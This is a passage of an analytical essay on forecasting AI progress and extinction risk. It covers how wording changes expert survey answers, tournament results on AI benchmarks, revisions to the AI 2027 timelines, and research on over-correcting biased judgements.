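Questions about danger have attracted more criticism than questions about dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how Grace and colleagues framed their extinction question. The 2023 survey included several versions of the question, which gives some idea of how much the framing mattered. Everyone divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Those who went on to the extinction questions then each answered one of three, chosen at random.

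| What people gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The medians look stable across the different forms of the question, but the means differ. The mean was 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome and 16.2% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The 9% should be the higher figure, since "extremely bad" covers more outcomes and the question assumed that human-level AI would be built. A likely explanation is that people without a firm view start from an even split, which gives 20% to each of five outcomes but 50% to each answer to a yes-or-no question. The critics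 therefore have a point about the highest estimates, although asking directly about extinction did not raise the median.

The last row also breaks a rule of probability. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The difference between 51% and 47% is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

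A median can exaggerate small changes when many people give round answers. The median in the table doubled from 5% to 10% because the share of people answering 10% or more rose from just under half to just over half. The same thing seems to have happened between surveys. Portfolio reports that the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. Across all three extinction questions, the share answering at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%.

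Open questions give yet another impression. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. As it points out, this doesn't contradict the other survey, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about current problems. But a newspaper could use one result to report that half of AI researchers fear a serious risk of extinction, and the other to report that hardly any do.

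The answer options may matter too. Kestin and Soares had their Harvard audience choose from ranges instead of writing a number, and they list this as one possible reason the audience's estimates were so far above the researchers'.

### One in thirty million

These effects are small compared with one the Forecasting Research Institute found among college graduates. For the report on its 2022 tournament, it surveyed 912 graduates and asked for probabilities as percentages. The median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answers were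 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

The estimate of AI risk fell by a factor of 600,000. The percentages may have been inflated, but the low answers people gave with a scale are hard to believe too. A species with a 1-in-15-million chance of dying out every 77 years would last more than a billion years on average, while mammal species usually last around a million. Most respondents had probably never considered whether extinction is closer in likelihood to a coin toss or a lightning strike, so they used the form of the question to judge what number was plausible.

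The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so its results don't show which mattered more. People argued about this under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One participant blamed the format, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. To him, 0.1% feels like a low estimate and "1 in a thousand" like a high one, though they are equal. Another participant suspected the examples, and suggested giving some people the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others only common events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die, which would be an easy way to separate the two explanations.

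An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's own forecasters, because most of the experts already had opinions on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI shows that they at least don't treat 1% as the smallest possible answer. But the effect among the public was so large that a much weaker one would still matter. A critic in the discussion pointed out that the employee could be right even if asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. The experts' 3% for AI would then become about 1 in 330,000.

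Grace and colleagues also expect AI researchers to be less affected than the public, because of their training with numbers. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, not the lower ones we would expect if experience with rare events reduced estimates. This is weak evidence, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject. The employee said that the institute had begun a project on forecasting low probabilities. Until a study randomly assigns experts to one format or the other, there is reason to distrust any expert median of a few percent that comes from a single format.

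This effect probably influences the 40% forecast less, because people know from everyday life what a 40% chance is like, and "2 in 5" doesn't suggest a lottery. The effect matters more if the forecaster is shrinking her 40% towards an anchor that came from a survey. If she weights the two equally on the log-odds scale, an anchor of 2% gives a forecast of about 10%, while an anchor of 1 in 30 million gives about 0.015%.

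### Steps and scenarios

A forecaster can also change her answer by splitting the question into steps. She might decide that a catastrophe requires six things to happen, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. If she gives every step 65%, the result is 0.65⁶, or about 7.5%. If she gives every step 80%, it is about 26%. She could hardly justify choosing 80% over 65%, or the reverse, but the higher figure more than triples the final answer.

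Splitting a forecast into steps can help the forecaster notice steps that a vivid story would hide, but it can also push the estimate too low. She has to estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened, which people find difficult. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI progress will be fast. Each of six steps is 95% likely if it is fast and 20% likely if it is slow, and nothing else links them. Taken separately, each step has a 65% chance, and multiplying the six chances together gives 7.5%. The correct chance that all six happen is 0.6 × 0.95⁶ + 0.4 × 0.2⁶, or 44%. Once the first step has happened, progress is probably fast, so the chance of the next step rises to 86%, then 93%, then about 95% for the rest.

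Caution causes a similar error. If six steps are each 95% likely, the catastrophe has a 74% chance. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 80% for anything so speculative will get 26%, and will probably feel that she has been moderate throughout. A chain also covers only one route to the catastrophe, so its result is a minimum unless she adds the others. (It can err in the other direction if she has left out a necessary step.)

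Listing alternative scenarios tends to raise an estimate. A list reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked, and they seldom give any item on it a probability close to zero. Suppose there are ten independent ways for a catastrophe to happen, each with a 0.1% chance. The total probability is about 1%, but someone unwilling to go below 3% for any of them gets at least 26%. Percentages make this worse, since even 1% for each scenario, which looks cautious, gives a total of nearly 10%.

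Trained forecasters may not give a higher total when a question names specific dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to less than 0.5%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians don't have to add up exactly, but there is no sign here that naming the dangers inflated the total.

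The same reluctance to give extreme probabilities therefore lowers an estimate built from steps and raises one built from scenarios. This may explain some of the disagreement between the two camps that argued about AI risk in 2023, since the sceptics asked what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen and the concerned asked what would have to go right to avoid one. If a sceptic lists six things that must all go wrong and gives each an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. If a concerned person does the same with six things that must all go right, the chance of survival is 26%, so the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Their estimates differ by 48 points even though they were equally cautious at every step.

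As a check, the forecaster can write one chain that leads to catastrophe and another that leads to safety, and see whether their probabilities add up to 100%. If they come to 26% each, either the missing 48 points belong to futures that neither chain describes, or she set the probabilities of the steps too low. She should find out which before she publishes either number.

### What can be corrected

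No experiment described here shows which wording is right. Grace and colleagues treat the large wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of their own results, since even the average of thousands of answers to one question may be a poor guide. A reader can still avoid relying on a single, arbitrary form of the question.

For dates, averaging over the forms works reasonably well. The two forms gave 17 and 34 years, and the combined forecast of 24 years differs from each by a factor of √2. Most experts who talk to journalists name a year, so if an expert who sees even odds in ten years had also answered in the other form, his combined forecast would probably have been about 14 years. That assumes he is as sensitive to wording as the average respondent, and that the combined forecast is a better guess than either answer alone. Readers who prefer a single form can recompute the dates with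 Tom Adamczewski's free software for analysing the answers, which *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces.

Averaging is unreliable for tiny probabilities. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is 1%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 1 in 38,000. When the averaging method changes the result almost 400-fold, we should conclude that the survey did not measure the respondents' beliefs about the risk.

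A person working on her own forecast can do better than a survey, because she can answer both forms of the question and then think about why her answers disagree. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 40%, then asks herself in what year the chance will have reached 40% and answers 2070. If the risk is the same each year from 2026, the second answer implies a 58% chance by 2100. She may realise she was picturing a danger that peaks around mid-century and then recedes, in which case she can keep both answers. If she finds no such reason, she can average the two probabilities on the log-odds scale, which gives 49%.

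She can also use the disagreement to estimate how noisy her answers are. The two answers differ by about 0.7 in log-odds, which suggests that wording alone gives each a standard error of roughly 0.5. If she shrinks her estimate towards a base rate, she should include this error in the noise, halving its variance if she has already averaged the two answers.

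## How have forecasts of AI progress, and corrections to them, fared?

Rewording a question shows how unsteady a forecast is, but only outcomes show whether a correction improves it. Outcomes are now known for many forecasts of AI progress made between 2021 and 2025. Some of the people who made them had added time for unforeseen problems, discounted the views of enthusiasts, or deferred to people with good records, and the forecaster with the 40% estimate might copy these corrections. The outcomes so far are mostly test scores, company revenues and early predicted dates that have passed. Forecasts of catastrophe, and most forecasts of when AI will match people at everything, are still unresolved.

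### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants completed four stages over four months, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

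By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows how likely each group had considered the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
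| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and together they favour the experts' forecasts by perhaps three or four to one. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the questions were independent.

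The experts' advantage didn't extend to climate technology, where both groups expected more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. One possible reason for the difference is that companies have to finance and build hydrogen plants, while a single laboratory can set a record on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems.

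Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The advice to trust the forecasters with the better record is therefore hard to apply. In 2022 the superforecasters were the ones with records, so a reader who followed that advice would have got the worse forecasts on AI and the better ones on hydrogen.

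Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. These results cover all the questions together, so they don't show that extending the trend would have predicted the AI scores. Neither rule helps forecast extinction, since assuming no change puts the risk at zero whatever the evidence.

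Readers can't yet use the tournament's short-range accuracy scores to choose between forecasters who gave high estimates of long-range risk and those who gave low ones. The institute compared each participant's accuracy with his or her estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a strong relationship would have been visible. A weak one could still exist, especially since 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly.

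Correcting for the superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress might close little of the gap between their median of 0.38% for extinction from AI and the experts' 3%. Suppose one superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and extinction a 0.76% chance if it did. If the recent surprises made her certain that advanced AI would arrive, her estimate would only double, to about a quarter of the experts' figure. The rest of the gap would come from what she thinks advanced AI would do to people, which no benchmark has tested. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

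### Should the enthusiasts have been discounted?

AI Impacts' claim that selection makes published AI dates decades too early would justify a large discount on enthusiasts' forecasts. A survey about 2025 shows how such a discount affects one-year forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses answers from 421 people, whom the organisers recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. These respondents were strong candidates for a selection discount, as half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

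The figures in the last column of the table were calculated by cutting the predicted growth by a quarter. The other figures come from Epoch AI.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Forecast with a quarter less growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 55% |
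| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 51% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 36% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $13.2bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.6% |

The discount improves two of the seven forecasts and makes five worse. The forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on software repairs, and too low on the other two benchmarks. Part of the error on Cybench, a hacking test, came from allowing for companies' incentives. Many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny, and they overestimated this reluctance.

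Respondents underestimated AI revenue, which is the most surprising result because enthusiasts seem likely to exaggerate how much money AI will make. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents did overestimate how much the public would worry about AI, perhaps because they worry about it so much themselves.

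In the survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about dates, if one thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Accurate forecasts of test scores therefore don't show that the enthusiasts' dates are right.

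Some very early forecasts have already failed. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and grades public statements, rates this as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, but it did not. Adding a few years to these dates would have improved them. Other early forecasts will soon be tested. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a more precise definition, so that people can tell whether the prediction came true, and puts the chance at around 6%.

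### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters can sometimes learn that they are overconfident before any outcome is known. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked visitors to his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities, he asked for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how an AI system would rank against the human participants in a programming contest. Carlini plotted the answers in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) and found that no possible result lay inside more than half of the ranges. At least half of the people who answered will therefore be wrong, although each was supposed to have only a 10% chance of being wrong.

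People who are well calibrated in general could do badly on a single question like this through bad luck, but Carlini reports the same pattern across all his questions. If errors follow a normal distribution, a range that contains the answer half the time must be made about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. At most half of the ranges on the contest question can be right, so they may need to be widened by more than that.

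Widening a range gives more probability to both faster and slower progress, so this correction doesn't favour either direction. Carlini sees the same overconfidence in people who expect AI to put everyone out of work soon and in people who say language models will never be useful. He hadn't yet graded any answers when he wrote, and his readers may not resemble other forecasters. Still, anyone can copy the method by collecting colleagues' ranges and checking whether they overlap enough for most of them to be right.

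### AI 2027 and its adjustments

The AI Futures Project has corrected its forecasts in public more thoroughly than anyone else in the field. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, already had a good record. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as mostly right. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Two of the errors he lists are events that Kokotajlo predicted too late. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

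In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) describe the calculations behind the story. They forecast when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Their trend model extends the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Their gaps model estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks, then adds time for skills those tasks don't require, such as working without regular feedback. They and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave forecasts adjusted for factors outside the models. The table shows medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

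| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Gaps model | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Adjusted forecast | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

All of them moved their dates a year or two later than the gaps model. At the time they mentioned geopolitics and the economy, but didn't explain how they chose the size of the shift. Lifland gave more reasons in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He thought the models might rest on confused ideas, use a poor framework or leave something out, and other ways of forecasting seemed to give later dates. This is the correction Ord and colleagues proposed for a flawed argument, except that Lifland made it intuitively.

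#### What the critics found

In mid-2025 a computational physicist went through the code and published a long critique. His main target was the assumption, to which Lifland had given a 45% chance, that progress would accelerate in a particular way. Each doubling of task length would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. An infinite number of doublings then takes only

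4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do infinitely long tasks by about the start of 2029, whether it starts from tasks of 15 minutes or of a fraction of a second. The critic saw little evidence for choosing this curve over many others, and thought the recent acceleration in the data could be temporary.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to fix several mistakes and paid the critic $500. They defended the general approach because nobody has data on some of the most important factors and they knew of no better model. Lifland and Jurkovic now warn on their page that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They also respond to the point about the starting length, saying that anyone who assumes much shorter tasks should consider acceleration less likely. That is a reasonable defence of using judgement, but if the result depends so little on what AI can do today, the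 model adds less to their judgement than its graphs suggest.

Other changes moved the dates a long way. In May 2025 Lifland revised both models after suggestions from another reader, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research. The trend model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the gaps model's from December 2028 to March 2030. In December the forecasters disclosed a bug in how the code calculated AI's growing speed-up of progress on the way to a superhuman coder. For a speed-up of 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the end, they intended a halfway value of 1.87-fold, but the code produced 3.06-fold. The bug had made the median about nine months too early.

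Lifland's adjustment therefore turned out to be useful. He had moved the date from late 2028 to 2030 because the model might contain mistakes, and it contained some large ones. In an August 2026 AI Futures Project update, he wrote that he was glad he had done so and that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. But he was still forecasting a similar milestone, so he was comparing 2030 with his own later opinion. The model's errors are better evidence that the adjustment was sensible. Forecasters should reduce an allowance for undiscovered errors once those errors are found and fixed, or they will correct for them twice. Lifland seems to recognise this, since he now makes a smaller allowance for a newer model that his group has tested more thoroughly.

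#### Adjustments in both directions

The group's newer model, published in December 2025, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In January 2026, Lifland's adjusted date for this was about a year and a half later than the model's. His adjusted date for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy. A fixed rule of adding two years would have moved both dates later.

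By August the three authors were making different adjustments to similar results. Kokotajlo moved the forecast for an automated coder one month earlier. Lifland moved it later to allow for undiscovered errors and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. These changes make the forecast later as well as less confident, because only widening the distribution would also have raised the probability for the next year or so. In an earlier exchange, the AI Futures Project attributed the largest remaining difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's adjustments to a "pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents will become automated coders.

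Some corrections are hidden in a forecast's inputs. One of the group's methods starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, and that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months. The gain must grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested to him a doubling time of roughly three and a half months, which would give late 2027. He chose five months partly because he respects the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, who think the gain is growing more slowly. Averaging Kokotajlo's date with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

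The group now also uses two other methods, one based on task length and one on company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing. Lifland did see the results of a simplified version before choosing some of his inputs. Agreement between three methods is weaker evidence when the same people chose the inputs for each.

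#### How the dates moved

The project has also published a history of the two men's median dates for AGI, some of which it reconstructed from old statements.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| End of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
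| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported the later dates given in 2025 as a retreat from a prediction that AI would transform the world in 2027. That exaggerated the change, because 2027 had been the forecasters' most likely year, while the newer dates were medians. In the gaps model of April 2025, the most likely year was 2027 but the median was December 2028, because the range of possible dates extended much further after 2027 than before it.

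The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because of a new version of the data on task length. In August both the evidence and the models had improved, but the dates became only slightly earlier. Anyone who had treated the delays of 2025 as a trend and added another year in January would have moved their forecast in the opposite direction from Kokotajlo's and Lifland's.

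The meaning of the dates has changed too. Since August 2026 the group has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. It concedes its earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Readers who want a forecast of the actual date now have to add their own allowance for deliberate delays. And if governments intervene, a missed date will be weak evidence about the forecasters' skill.

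### Measuring the pace

The *AI 2027* scenario made specific predictions, so the AI Futures Project could compare them with events and correct its forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a pace, where 1 means it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on the type of average, and the project used 0.65. Most of the scenario's descriptions of what AI would be doing by the end of 2025 were roughly right.

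The average combines very different results. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Task length grew at 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the originally published graph, which contained an error, or the corrected model. The speed-up of AI research from AI was behind schedule mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start.

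Dividing the remaining time by the pace gives a corrected date. In the story, AI goes from automating programming to far exceeding people during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, those 21 months become 32, which gives late 2027, and the end of 2027 becomes mid-2029. This correction resembles the uplifts that planners add to the cost of roads, but it comes from a single forecast, graded by its own authors. The correction also changes quickly. By August 2026 they put the pace at between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the measures and the average, and worked with 0.75. The extra time to add had fallen from 54% to 33%, and would be only 11% at a pace of 0.9.

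A forecaster who adjusted for the slower results of 2025 could easily have overcorrected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's mid-January predictions for the year. By early March, the forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too cautious. A few months later, the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, although on closer inspection this was less clear.

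### Which corrections would have helped?

Lifland's own record is the closest thing to a longer-term test of discounting enthusiasts' forecasts. In 2021 his median was about 2060, which reflected his general rule that people in AI and AI safety are selected for expecting early dates. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and by April 2025 it was 2031. All five of his recorded revisions over that period went in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to go either way, as should roughly be true for someone who uses evidence well, the chance of all five agreeing would have been one in sixteen. His discount was probably too large, or he was too slow to drop it.

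But Lifland recalls that he moved from 2038 to 2035 partly because he had been spending time around people who forecast earlier dates. A discount should guard against that kind of influence, so some of the change may have been a mistake. His revised dates are also forecasts, and if AGI arrives in 2060, the 2021 discount will have been right.

Adding years for delays would have made most of the benchmark forecasts worse and improved the forecasts of hydrogen, carbon capture and AGI by 2025. AI companies' revenue grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. This doesn't fit the idea that AI passes tests earlier than expected but has practical effects later, a version of which Epoch AI quotes with some approval. The planning fallacy is a better reason to add time when a company predicts its own product than when an outsider predicts the best score any company will achieve, because one company's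 delay needn't delay the best score when many are competing.

Deferring to superforecasters would also have made the AI benchmark forecasts worse. Their low probabilities for the mathematics results are a good reason not to replace an AI expert's forecast of AI progress with theirs. They remain a useful check on experts in other fields, as the climate questions show, and may yet prove right about AGI or extinction. Averaging the log-odds of superforecasters and experts would have given the four AI results a probability of about 16%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters and 24.6% from experts, which reduces the error from choosing the wrong group.

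If the 40% forecast concerns AI, the forecaster can apply these lessons to only part of it. Suppose she gives advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 50% chance if it does. The superforecasters would have needed to triple their odds to match the experts on the AI questions. If she underestimated progress by as much, tripling her odds would raise her 80% to 92% and her overall forecast to 46%. If she instead overestimated progress as badly as the people who promised AGI by 2025, a few extra years would hardly matter to a forecast that runs to 2100. Almost all of the uncertainty is in the 50% chance of catastrophe, and none of the forecasts scored so far bears directly on it.

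## When does correcting make a forecast worse, and how can that be prevented?

A forecaster with no outcomes to learn from has to guess how wrong she is before correcting her estimate. A correction brings her closer to the right figure only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as her error. For example, halving the odds of the 40% forecast improves it on the log-odds scale if the right figure is below 32%, but makes it worse if the right figure is higher.

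A correction can also make a forecast worse when the forecaster's guesses about her error are right on average but noisy. Suppose her log-odds are too high by 0.3, and her guesses about such errors are typically off by 0.5. If she does nothing, her squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. If she subtracts her guess, her expected squared error rises to 0.5², or 0.25. She can reduce the added error by shrinking her guess toward zero, but then a faint suspicion of bias will hardly change her forecast.

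### What people do when they try to correct themselves

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke proposed that a person can remove a bias only if she notices it, wants to remove it, knows its direction and size, and can adjust her judgement. Stafford (2016) redrew their diagram of these steps in *The process of mental contamination and mental correction*. Someone who worries about her forecasts has usually completed the first two steps, but rarely knows the size of the bias. Wilson and Brekke also reviewed experiments in which people were warned about a bias (quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, 2010). Some warnings removed the bias, while others had no effect or led people to correct too little or too much.

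An experiment in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) produced an over-correction. In it, 83 university students did a task that brought certain character traits to mind. Then, in a seemingly unrelated task, they judged a person whose behaviour could look good or bad. The researchers reminded half of them of the first task. Students without the reminder judged the person in line with those traits, while those with the reminder leaned the other way, probably because they tried to remove the first task's influence and removed too much. Later researchers failed to reproduce some well-known experiments of this type, so the result is better evidence that over-correction can happen than that it usually does.

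Richard Petty and Duane Wegener explain such results with the flexible correction model. People correct according to their own theory of which way a bias pushes them and how far, and that theory may be wrong. In *Flexible correction processes in social judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) found that a likable speaker influenced people's attitudes, but the effect disappeared when the researchers asked them to remove any bias. The participants' theory fitted in that case, but a listener who wrongly believes that a speaker's charm has swayed her will still mark him down, which creates a bias against him. The request to remove bias also didn't make people more sensitive to the quality of the arguments, so correcting for a bias doesn't replace checking the evidence again.

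The wording of a warning also affects whether people correct. In three studies with 333 students, reported in *The smell of bias*, some were told that the context was biasing their judgement and others were told to correct only if they felt it might be. The first group always corrected. The second corrected when the source of the bias was obvious but not when it was subtle. A forecaster who hears that her whole field is biased may therefore lower her estimate even if the bias didn't affect it, while one who corrects only when she senses bias will miss the subtle kinds.

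People also over-correct when they try to disregard information. *Overcorrection* describes a study in which participants compared two job candidates. One had two positive letters of recommendation, and the other had two positive letters and a negative one that later turned out to be irrelevant. The participants should have rated the candidates equally, but they preferred the one with the irrelevant letter. Similarly, a forecaster who discovers a mistake in one argument for a catastrophe could end up with a lower estimate than if she had never heard the argument.

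### Managers and sales forecasts

Companies often correct forecasts by intuition, and they can soon tell from sales whether it helped. Typically, a computer forecasts demand for a product from its past sales, and a planner then changes the forecast to allow for factors it leaves out, such as a promotion. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies to find out which of these changes improved accuracy.

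Lowering a forecast improved accuracy much more often than raising it. When planners raised a forecast, they were also more likely to be moving it in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues take this as a sign of general optimism. Planners presumably hope for high sales, so they may raise a forecast on little evidence but need a good reason to lower it.

An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it is too large. If the computer forecasts 1,000 units, the planner raises this to 1,200 for a promotion, and the company sells 1,080, the planner has correctly predicted higher sales but increased the error from 80 units to 120. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for practitioners based on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) asked whether accuracy would suffer if planners made half as many changes, and concluded that planners adjust forecasts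 far too often.

These planners made too many changes even though they could compare them with actual sales, so a forecaster who will never see the outcome has little reason to trust her instinct for adjusting. If she records her corrections on short-range questions, she should score the upward and downward ones separately, as in the analysis, because a good average may hide a habit of harmful changes in one direction.

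### Counting one fault several times

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 30% chance, then thinks of three reasons to lower it: her community consists of people who were already worried, its leaders have made mistaken predictions before, and outsiders disagree with it. She halves the odds for each reason, so her forecast falls to 18%, then 10%, then 5%.

All three reasons may reflect a single fact, for example that her community attracts people who find speculative arguments too convincing. Such people would join because they were worried, make mistaken predictions, and disagree with outsiders. In that case, she has three signs of one bias and should halve the odds only once, which gives 18%. Similarly, if three people each tell her that a clock is ten minutes fast, she should put it back by ten minutes, not thirty. Their agreement makes her more confident that the error is ten minutes.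 If they had said five, ten and fifteen, she would average their answers.

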